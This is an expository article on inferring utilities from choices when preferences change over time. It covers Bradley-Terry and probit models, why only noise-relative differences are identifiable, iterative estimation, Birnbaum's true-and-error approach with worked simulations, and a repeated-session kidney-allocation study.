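# Estimating utilities from choices when preferences drift or fluctuate

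## How choices reveal utilities, and what changes when preferences move

Utility estimation means inferring an agent's preferences, as numbers, from its choices. Each option has a number, called its utility, and the agent prefers options with higher utilities. Observers cannot see these numbers, but they can see that a commuter took the bus instead of driving, or that a bird fed at one patch instead of another, and work out which utilities would make those choices likely. Economists, psychologists and marketing researchers do this routinely, and *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) also mentions ecologists who study what animals eat and where they move. The agent may also be a computer program, such as a language model choosing between two outcomes.

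An agent may answer the same question differently on two occasions because it made an error or because its preferences changed while the observer was collecting data. Many models rule out the second explanation by assuming that preferences stay constant over time. *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2022) describes that assumption as possibly too strong for some applications, since tastes might evolve and the circumstances of the moment can affect a repeated choice.

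### From utilities to choice probabilities

An agent with fixed utilities and no errors would answer a repeated question the same way every time. A random utility model allows for inconsistency by adding a random term to each option's utility at every choice. The sum is the option's latent utility, and the agent picks the option whose latent utility is highest. The idea goes back to a 1927 model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which a person perceives the strength of each of two things with some error and then compares the perceived strengths (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, 2023).

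Write d for the utility of A minus the utility of B. The agent chooses A whenever the noise in B's favour is smaller than d, so the probability of choosing A rises with d. How it rises depends on the distribution of the noise. Suppose each random term follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that arises as the distribution of the largest of many random draws. The result is the Bradley–Terry model:

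P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Put differently, the log-odds of choosing A, meaning the logarithm of P/(1 − P), equal d. If the random terms are normal instead, the result is the probit model:

P(A over B) = Φ(d / s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

There is no strong reason to treat either curve as the true one. Hamilton and colleagues recount a rationale from 1967, in which a sensation results from a great many small stimuli. The noise is normal if the sensation is their average, and often Gumbel if it is their maximum. Hamilton and colleagues add that the two models usually give very similar fits, and the lecture notes *discrete choice and glm* attribute the difference between the noise curves to the thickness of the tails. The two models do measure utility in different units. The noise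 in a Bradley–Terry difference has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so a difference of 1 is a weaker preference there (a choice probability of 0.731) than in a probit model with s = 1 (0.841).

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys its uses, from tennis rankings to the training of language models. For language models, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward function so that the difference between the two responses' rewards predicts which one people prefer.

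### Estimating a fixed difference

Suppose an agent with fixed preferences chooses between A and B n times, independently, and picks A on k of those occasions. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choices under a given d, is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the d that makes this as large as possible. Setting the slope of the logarithm to zero gives p = k/n, so the estimate is log(k / (n − k)), the log-odds of the observed split. With many options, the log-likelihood is a sum of such terms over all the pairs, and the observer fits all the utilities together. Options that were never paired directly can still be compared through other options, because utility differences add. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 0.5 higher than C's, then A's is 1.5 higher than C's.

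The accuracy of the estimate depends on its Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak. If it curves sharply, even slightly wrong values of d fit the data noticeably worse. In the Bradley–Terry model each choice contributes p(1 − p) to the information, and the standard error is roughly one over the square root of the total information. For a true difference of 1, p is 0.731 and each choice contributes 0.197. Halving the standard error takes four times as many choices, so it falls from about 0.23 after 100 choices to about 0.11 after 400.

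Strong preferences are harder to measure. When the utility difference d is 3, the agent picks A 95% of the time, each choice adds only 0.045 to the information about d, and the standard error after 100 choices is 0.47. There is a 38% chance that the agent picks A in all of 20 choices. If that happens, the likelihood keeps rising as d grows, so the estimate is infinite. Fang and colleagues give the general condition, which dates from 1957. A unique finite estimate exists only if, however the options are split into two groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other. The usual remedy is a prior, a starting assumption that makes extreme values unlikely. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) uses a prior in which an option's chance of beating an average option is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

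### Why only differences relative to the noise can be recovered

These formulas depend only on the differences between utilities, so adding the same constant to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. In the worked example in *A simple model of choice* (2019), with normal noise of standard deviation 1 on each option, utilities of 53 and 51 give the first option a probability of 0.92, as do utilities of 3 and 1. Analysts therefore fix one option's utility at zero or make all the utilities sum to zero.

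The unit of measurement is also arbitrary. In the probit model, a utility difference of 1 with noise of 1 and a difference of 2 with noise of 2 both give a choice probability of 0.841. Choices can therefore determine only the ratio of a utility difference to the size of the noise, and the Bradley–Terry formula takes the noise as its unit. Betancourt calls the arbitrary zero point translation redundancy and the arbitrary unit scale redundancy.

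Noise makes the strength of a preference measurable. A perfectly consistent agent picks A over B every time, whether the difference in utility is 1 or 100, so its choices reveal only an ordering. Measuring strength therefore depends on the shape of the noise distribution. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2020) shows how to estimate a preference without assuming that shape. The method requires only that the agent has a fixed preference and chooses the preferred option more than half the time, and the observer need not know the error rates. The estimator is the preference that disagrees least with the observed choices. It converges on the true preference as randomly drawn questions accumulate, under some technical conditions. The main one is that near any pair with x at least as good as y, there is a pair with a strict preference in the same direction.

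*Recovering Utility* (2023), by Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, shows that an observer who has the preference exactly right from the start can still end up with the wrong utility function. For example, the observer could divide a correct utility function by 2, then by 3, then by 4 and so on, adding a constant each time to keep its overall size from vanishing. Every function in the sequence ranks the options correctly, but the sequence flattens towards a constant function, which would mean the agent is indifferent between everything. A noise term of known size prevents this, because a flatter utility function would predict inconsistent choices more often than the observer sees them.

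Noise in people's choices does not supply the scale that some uses of utilities need. Jonas, a statistician who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives comparisons between studies and decisions under uncertainty as examples. He suggests asking graded questions, such as how many times worse it would be to lose a leg than an arm, but concedes that respondents may find these much harder to answer.

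Because of the scale problem, an observer who follows one agent over time cannot distinguish a change in noise from a uniform shrinking or stretching of all the utility differences. If a tired agent's noise doubles while the utilities stay the same, a Bradley–Terry difference of 1 behaves like a difference of 0.5, and the choice probability drops from 0.731 to 0.622. Halving the utility difference would have the same effect. But an overall change in noise cannot explain a preference reversal, or A's lead over B growing while B's lead over C shrinks.

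### What happens when preferences move

It helps to distinguish four kinds of inconsistency. A response error is a choice that goes against the agent's preferences at that moment, for example because the agent misread the question. Fluctuation occurs when utilities vary around a stable average, as appetite does. Drift is gradual change that accumulates, and a switch is an abrupt change from one set of utilities to another.

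A model with fixed utilities is most wrong when preferences switch. Suppose the utility difference between A and B is +1 for the first 200 choices and −1 for the next 200. The agent picks A about 146 times in the first half and about 54 times in the second. Pooling the choices gives 200 for each option and an estimated difference of 0, so the agent looks indifferent although it never was. The standard formula gives this estimate a standard error of 0.10, and more data of the same kind would shrink that error without correcting the estimate.

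Fluctuation has milder effects than drift and is harder to detect. In a probit model with a mean difference of 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the choice probability is 0.841. If the difference also varies from choice to choice, independently and normally with a standard deviation of 1, the two variances add and the probability falls to Φ(1/√2) = 0.760. A fixed difference of 1 with noise of standard deviation √2 would give the same probability and, because the choices are independent, the same distribution of data. An observer who assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 will therefore estimate the difference as 0.71.

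Fluctuation shrinks the estimated difference between two options without changing its sign, but with three options it can change their estimated ranking. Suppose A is better than B by a steady 1, and better than C by 1.2 on average, but C's utility fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1. Estimates based on comparisons with A then place B 1 below A and C only 0.85 below, so C appears better than B even though it is worse on average.

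The next table applies the Bradley–Terry model to one pair of options under five histories. It gives the long-run share of choices that go to A, the utility difference an observer would estimate by pooling all the choices, and the agent's true utility difference at the end.

| History of the agent | Share for A | Pooled estimate | True difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed difference of 1 | 0.731 | 1.00 | 1 |
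| Fixed difference of 1, but one answer in ten is random | 0.708 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Independent fluctuation around 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.697 | 0.83 | varies around 1 |
| Steady drift from 2 to 0 | 0.717 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Switch from +1 to −1 halfway | 0.500 | 0.00 | −1 |

With 400 choices the share has a standard error of about 0.02, so we cannot use the total alone to distinguish random answers, fluctuation and drift. Drift and switches, however, show up in the order of the choices. Random answers limit consistency, since an agent who answers at random one time in ten picks even a vastly better option only 95% of the time. Repeating a question after short and long gaps helps separate errors from real change.

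A switching agent's utilities are a good deal easier to estimate if the observer knows when each choice was made. If the order is lost, the choices become a mixture, in which each choice comes from one of two sets of utilities and nobody knows which. A single pair of options is then not enough to recover both sets, because an equal mixture of utility differences of +1 and −1 is indistinguishable from indifference. More options can help. Fang and colleagues report a 2022 proof that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is identifiable for almost all utility values if there are at least five options and the data cover every pair. Identifiable means that unlimited data would single out one answer. The result doesn't hold for all values because some different mixtures give the same choice probabilities, and Fang and colleagues cite an explicit construction of them.

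Economists have modeled fluctuation directly. Aboutaleb et al. (2020), in *Sparse Covariance Estimation in Logit Mixture Models*, describe a two-layer version. Each person's mean taste comes from a normal distribution across the population, and each choice uses a fresh draw from a second normal distribution around that mean. Estimating both layers takes several observations per person. *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* (2019) simulates consumers in the same way, with two thirds of the variance in taste between people and one third within them. Such models may be able to separate fluctuation from noise because tastes multiply attributes of the options. Fluctuating sensitivity to price affects a choice between two products only when their prices differ, whereas the Gumbel noise is the same in both cases. The examples above attach utilities directly to options, so fluctuation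 and noise can't be separated this way.

On one view, whether the random term stands for error or for changing preferences is partly a matter of interpretation. *Panel Data Estimation of Individual Demand in Markets with Many Consumers* (2026) treats the term as a time-varying shock to preferences that represents a taste for variety. The formula is the same as when the term stands for error, but its meaning for the agent is different. Someone who buys vanilla on Monday and chocolate on Tuesday because their appetite changed got what they wanted both times, while someone who switched because they misread the label did not.

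### What there is to estimate

Estimating utilities has one right answer when preferences are fixed, but when preferences change, the observer has to decide what to estimate.

One candidate is the current utility, which matters to anyone about to act on the agent's behalf. In the switching example it is −1, and an observer who knows when the switch happened can estimate it from the last 200 choices alone, with a standard error of 0.16. The pooled estimate has a smaller standard error but is wrong by 1. An observer who does not know when or how fast preferences changed must choose how long a window of recent choices to use.

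Another option is the average utility over some period. This makes sense under fluctuation, where the average is the stable part of the preference. Under drift, the average depends entirely on the period chosen, and under a switch it may not match the utility at any time in that period. Pooling does not quite recover this average either. In the drifting case above, the average difference is 1 but the pooled estimate is 0.93, because the choice curve flattens at large differences, so a strong preference early on adds less to the total than its size would warrant.

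The most ambitious goal is to estimate the whole path of utilities over time. Fang and colleagues mention models that replace each fixed utility with a function of time. These functions need some restriction, because if the difference in utility between two options could take any value at every moment, each choice would have its own difference, and maximizing the likelihood would push each difference to plus or minus infinity. Estimates of a path therefore always use choices from neighbouring moments, by assuming that utilities change smoothly, in small random steps, or only at a few switches. This assumption matters most where choices are sparse.

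### Two meanings of convergence

Claims about how fast a method converges can refer to two unrelated things. One is statistical convergence, the fall in estimation error as the observer sees more choices. For a fixed pair of utilities, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices. When the number of options also grows, the error depends on which options are compared with each other. Fang and colleagues review results showing that, when pairs are selected at random, the largest error among n options still goes to zero if each option is compared with on the order of log n others.

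When an agent's preferences drift, older choices are less informative about its current utilities, so observing the agent for longer does not necessarily reduce the error in estimating them to zero. Asking more questions per day does help, because it gives more choices within any period over which the utilities barely change.

Computational convergence is the approach of an iterative method, one that repeats the same calculation to improve its answer, to its final result on a fixed set of data. With more than two options the maximum-likelihood equations generally have no closed-form solution. Zermelo's method works with strengths, which are exponentials of the utilities. It repeatedly replaces each option's strength by

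(total wins of i) / Σ_j [ (comparisons of i with j) / (strength of i + strength of j) ].

This always reaches the answer when a finite one exists, but often slowly. Newman rearranged the same equation into a different update:

Σ_j [ (wins of i over j) × (strength of j) / (strength of i + strength of j) ] / Σ_j [ (wins of j over i) / (strength of i + strength of j) ].

He proved that it arrives at the same estimate, and in some of his tests it did so over a hundred times faster.

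The speed-up depends on whether Newman's method updates the options one after another or all at once. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that the convergence factor stays below 1 when the options are updated in turn, but can exceed 1 when they are updated together. This factor is roughly the fraction of the remaining error that survives each pass once the method is close to the solution. As a borderline example, suppose A beats B 73 times out of 100, so the correct estimate of the utility difference is log(73/27) = 0.99, and both strengths start at 1. Updating A first gives it a strength of 73/27, and updating B then leaves B at 1, which gives the correct estimate after one pass. Updating both together gives A a strength of 73/27 and B a strength of 27/73, a utility difference of 1.99. The next pass returns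 both strengths to 1, so the estimate keeps alternating between 0 and 1.99.

Better computation does not reduce statistical error. Any of these methods that converges will estimate a difference close to zero from the 400 choices pooled across a switch from +1 to −1.

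## Repeating questions to separate errors from changed preferences

How often an agent chooses each option cannot, on its own, show whether the agent made errors or changed its preferences. To separate the two, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues developed the true-and-error approach, in which the observer asks the same question twice within a short session and again in later sessions. If preferences stay the same during a session, two different answers within it must include an error. Any disagreement between sessions beyond what such errors would produce comes from changed preferences.

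Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, use "replication" for asking a question again within a session and "repetition" for a later session. They mix the replications with filler questions, randomize the order and swap the positions of the options. Otherwise an agent might remember and repeat its first answer, which would make its error rate look too low.

### One question worked by hand

Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, gives the formulas for a single question. Let p be the share of sessions in which the agent truly prefers A, and let e be the rate of response errors. Errors are independent of each other, and e is below one half. The agent answers A twice if it prefers A and makes no error, or if it prefers B and makes two:

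P(AA) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(BB) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²

P(mixed) = 2e(1 − e)

With p = 0.6 and e = 0.1, the answers are AA in 49% of sessions, BB in 33% and mixed in 18%.

An observer can calculate e and p from the shares. The mixed share depends only on the error rate, and 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 gives e = 0.1 or 0.9, of which only 0.1 is below one half. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives P(AA) − P(BB) = (2p − 1)(1 − 2e). The left side is 0.16 and 1 − 2e is 0.8, so 2p − 1 = 0.2 and p = 0.6. An agent who always preferred A and had an error rate of 42% would also choose A 58% of the time, but would give mixed answers in 49% of sessions.

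A single question barely tests the model, because once p and e are fitted, the only remaining prediction is that "A then B" is as common as "B then A". If "A then B" occurred in 25 of 100 sessions and "B then A" in 5, the model would be wrong.

Now compare an answer in one session with an answer in the next, and suppose that the true preference differs between consecutive sessions 10% of the time. When the preference is the same, the answers disagree with probability 0.18, as before. When it has changed, they disagree unless exactly one of them is an error, so with probability 0.82. The total is

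0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.244.

Answers to a repeated question thus disagree 24.4% of the time between sessions and 18% of the time within them, and the difference is due to changed preferences. If w is the rate of disagreement within sessions and D the rate between them, the share of preferences that changed is (D − w)/(1 − 2w), which here is 0.064/0.64 = 0.1.

Comparing answers from sessions further apart shows how the preference changes. If the chance of changing depends only on the current preference, disagreement rises to about 39% between sessions five apart and 46% between sessions ten apart, and approaches 48.7% as the gap grows. If the agent instead picked a preference afresh for every session, disagreement would be 48.7% even between neighbouring sessions.

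The error rate takes far fewer sessions to estimate than the rate of change. After 20 sessions, the mixed share has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so error rates between 5% and 16% all lie within one standard error. The excess of 6.4 points is still smaller than its standard error. If the observer compares one answer from each session with one from the next, the excess reaches two standard errors after roughly 320 sessions.

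### The three parts of the model

Birnbaum and Wan's Markov True and Error model extends this reasoning to several related questions. It consists of a decision model, a Markov chain that describes how its parameters change from session to session, and an error model.

The decision model determines which preferences an agent can have. The example in *MARTER* uses three gambles: A pays $100 with a probability of 50%, B pays $92 with 58%, and C pays $84 with 66%. One candidate is the transfer of attention exchange (TAX) model. With the settings that Birnbaum and Wan chose, the utility of a gamble with probability q of winning is

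U = (2/3) × prize × q^γ / (q^γ + (1 − q)^γ),

where γ controls how strongly the agent responds to probability. At γ = 0.50 the utilities of A, B and C are 33.33, 33.14 and 32.60. At γ = 0.65 they are 33.33, 33.87 and 33.94, and the ranking has reversed. In between, the agent ranks them B, A, C at 0.55 and B, C, A at 0.60. A small drift in one parameter therefore turns the ranking around one step at a time.

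The approach also estimates utilities this way. The repeated answers show how often the agent held each ranking, and the decision model converts each ranking into a range of parameter values. Under TAX, for example, an agent who ranks the gambles B, A, C must have a γ between about 0.54 and 0.58. The answers don't show where in that range γ lies. If TAX is the wrong decision model, the utilities are wrong even when the rankings are known accurately.

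The rival decision model in the example is a lexicographic semiorder. The agent compares probabilities first and takes the likelier prize if they differ by more than a threshold. Otherwise it takes the larger prize. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, it prefers A to B and B to C, because the probabilities in each pair differ by only 8 points, but it prefers C to A, because those probabilities differ by 16. No utility function can represent this cycle, since A's utility would have to be both higher and lower than C's.

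In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The states here are the possible sets of true preferences. In Birnbaum and Wan's first simulation, the agent has a 10% chance per session of moving to each neighbouring value of γ. It can get from A, B, C to C, B, A only by passing through the two rankings between them, so its preferences drift. A chain with direct jumps between distant rankings would produce switches, and a chain with the same probabilities from every state would give a fresh draw each session.

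The error model gives each question its own error rate, which doesn't depend on the agent's true preferences. In the Bradley–Terry and probit models, by contrast, answers are least consistent when the two options' utilities are close. The probit model is a special case of the error model, with a single true ranking and error rates that fall as the utilities move apart.

Three questions asked twice give 64 possible answer patterns per session. The observer fits three error rates and the probabilities of eight sets of true preferences (the six rankings and the two directions of the cycle). Because the eight probabilities add up to 1, there are ten free parameters. Of the 64 pattern frequencies, 63 are independent, so 53 degrees of freedom remain for testing the model.

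### Seven simulated datasets

To test whether the analysis recovers the truth, Birnbaum and Wan simulated 10,000 sessions from each of seven processes. Six were Markov models with an error rate of 0.10 on every question, and the seventh generated each answer independently. The table gives the share of choices for each pair of gambles and the misfit of two restricted models. One allows only the four rankings that the TAX model produced above, and the other allows only the two rankings and two cycles that lexicographic rules can produce. A model is rejected at the 5% level if its misfit is above 75.7.

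| Dataset | True preferences | B over A | C over B | A over C | Misfit, TAX | Misfit, lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans 1 | Four rankings, gradual change | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 62 | 9,211 |
| Trans 2 | Two opposite rankings, persistent | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 62 | 62 |
| Trans 3 | Five rankings, gradual change | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 10,399 | 11,202 |
| Intrans 1 | Two rankings and both cycles, gradual change | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 4,620 | 60 |
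| Intrans 2 | One ranking and both cycles, persistent | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 7,705 | 68 |
| Intrans 3 | As Intrans 2, but drawn afresh each session | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 7,816 | 70 |
| iid 1 | Every answer independent | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 49 | 45 |

Five of the datasets have almost the same choice shares, and from those shares alone the agent would appear to rank C first, B second and A third. In Trans 2, the agent holds that ranking in two thirds of sessions and the reverse ranking in the rest. In Intrans 2 and Intrans 3, its preferences are cyclic in two thirds of sessions, so it has no utilities to estimate in those sessions.

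Most of these cases can be distinguished by their answer patterns. In all six Markov datasets, the fitted error rates were 0.10, and the estimated probability of every set of preferences was within 0.02 of its long-run value. Both restricted models fit Trans 2 because they allow its two rankings, but Trans 3 includes rankings that neither model allows, so neither fits it.

This analysis cannot distinguish Intrans 2 from Intrans 3 because it ignores the order of the sessions. When the answers in one session formed the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, the next session's answers formed the same cycle 65% of the time in Intrans 2 and 24% of the time in Intrans 3. Birnbaum and Wan also fitted a hidden Markov model to the whole sequence. The true state is "hidden" because the observer sees only error-prone answers. For Trans 1, they estimated the chance of moving to a neighbouring ranking at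 0.09; the true value was 0.10.

That fit had 112 free parameters and used 20,000 answer patterns, which it treated as coming from one agent. It used an iterative search, which reached the right region from uninformative starting values. With real data, Birnbaum and Wan advise starting the search from several points, because it can settle on an answer that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

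### Why independent answers remain ambiguous

Every model fits the dataset iid 1. The best unrestricted fit assigns a probability of 0.96 to the single ranking C, B, A, with error rates of about 0.35. But an agent who never makes an error could produce the same data by randomly choosing a ranking before each answer, with probability 0.65 for C, B, A and 0.35 for A, B, C. Mixtures that include cycles could also produce the data.

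When answers are independent, the frequency of each of the 64 patterns is a product of the three choice probabilities, so the patterns add no information beyond those three numbers. Three numbers cannot determine eight probabilities and three error rates. More sessions of the same kind would not help, because the parameters are not identifiable.

The same thing happens with the single question. Suppose the agent from the worked example redraws its preference before every answer, still preferring A 60% of the time and still making errors 10% of the time. Its answers are mixed in 48.7% of sessions, and the formulas return p = 1 and e = 0.42. The method has classified all the fluctuation as error, as it does with any change in preference that is faster than a session.

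A theory that ties error rates to utilities can narrow the possibilities. If the agent has one ranking and the probit model holds, the question about A and C should produce the fewest errors, because the utility difference between A and C is the sum of the differences in the other two questions. The probit model predicts an error rate of 0.21 for that question, given rates of 0.34 and 0.35 on the other two. The fitted rate was 0.35, and Birnbaum and Wan reject the probit model for these data.

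### When preferences change during a session

Everything so far assumes that true preferences don't change within a session. Birnbaum and Wan describe this as an approximation that has worked well in earlier applications, which assumed preferences were stable for about five minutes. In the single-question example, if 10% of preferences change between the two askings, mixed answers rise from 18% to 24.4%. The formulas then put the error rate at 14% instead of 10%, but the estimate of p rises only from 0.60 to 0.61.

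Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, tested this and a second assumption on data simulated from 57 models. The details are in *Supplement to Birnbaum and Quan (2020)*. In 48 of the simulations, they combined the six Markov chains with four sets of error rates. Half of these kept preferences fixed within each session, and the other half let the chain take a step between the first and second time a question was asked.

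In all 48, the estimated probability of any ranking or cycle that the agent never held was at most 0.01, so an observer would have drawn the right conclusion about cycles every time. The estimated error rates were less accurate. The true rate was 0.10 on every question, but the estimates were 0.11 or 0.12 for Trans 1, where preferences drifted slowly, and between 0.26 and 0.30 for Intrans 3, where the agent could adopt entirely new preferences halfway through a session. Intrans 3 was also the only case in which the estimated probabilities of the preferences were far off. The agent held one ranking and two cycles for a third of the time each, but the ranking's estimated probability was between 0.53 and 0.58.

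The observer would have detected the problem from the misfit, which was between 229 and 9,498 in the 24 simulations with changes inside sessions, against a critical value of 71. Among the 24 without such changes, it exceeded that value once, at 71.7. With a single question, the observer would not have noticed a stable chain, since changes from A to B are as common as changes from B to A. Related questions expose it because a new ranking often alters several answers at once, whereas independent errors at a rate of 0.10 make all three answers differ between the two askings in only 0.6% of sessions.

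In a second set of simulations, the error rate depended on the agent's true preferences. The agent held each of four sets of preferences in a quarter of sessions, with an error rate of 5% for two sets and 20% for the other two. The estimated shares of sessions were between 28% and 33% for the sets with the lower error rate and between 16% and 21% for the others. The misfit was again large, but the bias matters when estimating how often an agent holds a given preference. If distraction causes an agent to make more errors when it prefers B, the estimates will understate how often it prefers B.

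Evidence from other kinds of task suggests that people change state within a session. *Time-Evolving Psychological Processes Over Repeated Decisions* (Gunawan, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed three experiments in which people made long series of simple judgements, such as which way a cloud of dots was moving. In one experiment, average accuracy fell from about 90% to just above 80%. The paper compared three accounts of change, and the data favoured a hidden Markov process in which people alternate between modes of deciding from one trial to the next. These judgements have correct answers, so the result does not show that preferences shift within minutes, but it is better evidence against a constant error rate.

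Birnbaum and Quan have no general formula for how large the distortions can become. Every simulated dataset had 10,000 sessions, and they note that a small sample might not reveal a violation.

### The dispute over independent responses

Birnbaum's approach grew partly out of a disagreement with Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober. In 2011 the three reported an experiment in which 18 people each made about 800 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles. Their model allows a person's ranking of the gambles to vary, and the probability of choosing A over B is the probability that the ranking at that moment places A higher. It implies that for any three options, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to between 1 and 2. Their statistical test treats the 20 choices for a pair as independent draws with a constant probability,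 and the data passed with few exceptions.

Birnbaum objects that averages can pass this test even when the underlying preferences are cyclic. He imagines a person whose answers form a cycle in all 20 sessions, in one direction for the first 8 and in the other for the last 12. The three choice shares are 0.6 each and add up to 1.8, which is within the limit, although the answers in every session were inconsistent with a ranking. Averaging loses no information if the answers are independent, but otherwise it discards evidence contained in their patterns.

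It therefore matters whether real answers are independent. Birnbaum devised two tests of this for small samples, both based on counting how many answers differ between each pair of sessions. The first checks whether these counts vary more than independence allows, as they should if a change of preference alters many answers together. The second checks whether the counts rise with the time between sessions. In his analysis of the 2011 data, 10 of the 18 people failed the first test, and 9 showed a significant positive correlation on the second.

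Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), from Regenwetter's group, disagreed in *Reply*. They applied an older test, which counts how often a person's choice for a single pair changes from one presentation to the next. Only 17 or 18 of 540 tests (about 3%) were significant, no more than chance would produce. They also simulated independent data and found that Birnbaum's tests did not reject at exactly the stated rate. No participant failed either test on all three sets of gambles, although the sets were interleaved in the same experiment.

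Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Cha and colleagues found false-alarm rates between 4.2% and 6.4% at a nominal 5%. Their recalculation, with 18 people and three sets of gambles, gave 14 significant results out of 54 on one test and 15 on the other, where chance would give about three on each. The older test examines one pair at a time, so it cannot detect answers to different pairs changing together. It is also not very sensitive to slow change. For the agent in the worked example, independence predicts about 9.3 changes in 20 presentations, with a standard error of 2.2. The agent would average 4.6, so the test would often miss the change.

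Birnbaum and Wan used their simulations to answer the point about replication. They divided each dataset into 20 "participants" with 20 sessions each, all copies of the same agent. In the five datasets with persistent preferences, between 7 and 17 of the 20 copies failed the first test, and between 4 and 8 showed a significant positive correlation. A person whose answers are dependent can therefore fail a test on one set of gambles and pass it on another.

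The strongest objection concerns the assumption in true-and-error models that preferences can change between blocks of questions but not within them. In the 2011 experiment, the blocks existed only in the analysis, and some pairs were presented a second time before others had been presented once. Cha and colleagues point out that participants could not have known when they were supposed to change their minds. They add that if preferences may change at any moment, the model can fit any data. This criticism is strong for that experiment. It is weaker for a design with separate sessions that each ask every question twice, because the model then makes predictions that can fail, and Birnbaum and Quan's simulations show how the model fails.

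The clearest evidence of changing preferences comes from experiments of that design. Birnbaum reports that 18 of 136 participants reversed all 20 of their choices between one block and another at least once. Two independent answers to the same question differ with a probability of at most one half, so the probability of 20 reversals in a given pair of blocks is below one in a million. These 18 people produced hundreds of such pairs. One participant was perfectly consistent within each of two sessions a week apart, but gave opposite answers in the second session to all 60 questions, which response errors could hardly explain. The other 118 participants never reversed all their choices, so these results don't show that most people switch so completely.

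### What smaller samples can show

Few experiments will have 10,000 sessions, and the number needed depends on what is being tested. Birnbaum and Wan repeated their tests on simulated participants with 10, 20 and 100 sessions. Across the five datasets with persistent preferences, the first test detected dependence in 44, 66 and 100 of 100 participants respectively. The second test detected a positive correlation in 32, 30 and 38, so the extra sessions hardly helped. This is probably because most pairs of sessions in a long series are so far apart that the agent's earlier state no longer matters, and a slightly longer or shorter gap makes no difference.

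Dozens of sessions may be enough to establish whether an agent has cyclic preferences, if the cycles are common. In Intrans 1, the agent was cyclic half the time. If the same frequencies had come from 50 sessions, the evidence against purely transitive preferences would still be more than twice what is needed for significance. With so few sessions, most of the 64 patterns would hardly occur, so Birnbaum suggests merging them into 16 groups, which record how often each set of three answers appears and how often it appears twice in a session. *Bayesian methods for analyzing true-and-error models* (Lee, 2018) uses Bayesian inference instead of single best estimates and significance tests.

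The same formulas apply when many people each answer every question twice in one session, instead of one person doing so in many sessions. In that case, p is the share of people who prefer A, and the data contain no information about how anyone's preferences change. When an experiment asks each question only once per session, as older studies often did, analysts sometimes treat two consecutive sessions as one. Real changes in preference between the two sessions then inflate the estimated error rate, as in Birnbaum and Quan's simulations.

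Estimating one person's rates of change is the most demanding task. Birnbaum and Wan sketch a study in which participants come in for an hour a week for 20 weeks and complete ten short sessions each time, answering every question twice per session. That would give 200 sessions per person, more than in any experiment they knew of. Comparing sessions minutes apart with sessions a week apart would also show whether preferences change as time passes or as people answer questions.

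## Kidney-allocation choices recorded over several sessions

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 1,410 people recruited online to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Like Birnbaum's proposed design, the study asked questions twice within a session and again in later sessions, but it had far more participants and only a few sessions for each. The researchers wanted to know how much such moral preferences change within days, and how the changes affect AI systems trained on those preferences.

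Eight features described each patient: child dependents, years of life gained, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list, and the chance of rejecting the transplant. Participants completed up to five sessions, on average 45 hours apart. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions, 132 of whom completed all five. Most recruits dropped out or failed an attention check, so those who remained were probably more careful than average.

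Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and four were tied. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

### How often answers changed

For each repeated question, response stability is

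(times the person gave their more frequent answer) / (times the person saw the question).

The score is the share of presentations in which a participant gave their more frequent answer to a question. It runs from 0.5 to 1, and someone who picks the same patient in 8 of 10 presentations scores 0.8. On average, participants departed from their more frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question, and did so more often on hard questions. Two answers from the same person to the same question disagree more often than a single answer departs from the usual one. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of departing, two answers will disagree 32% of the time.

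Response stability doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so a participant who changes their mind before the last session can score the same 0.8 as one who makes two scattered mistakes. Someone answering at random would score, on average, 0.62 over ten presentations and 0.66 over six, rather than 0.5, because one answer usually occurs more often than the other by chance.

Answers were less stable when a participant's fitted utilities for the two patients were close, when their choices depended on more features, and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. The association with close utilities does not support this conclusion, since it also holds for a Bradley–Terry agent with fixed utilities. It may also be partly an artefact, because fitted utilities are measured relative to the noise, so a noisier participant has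 smaller fitted differences and appears to face harder questions.

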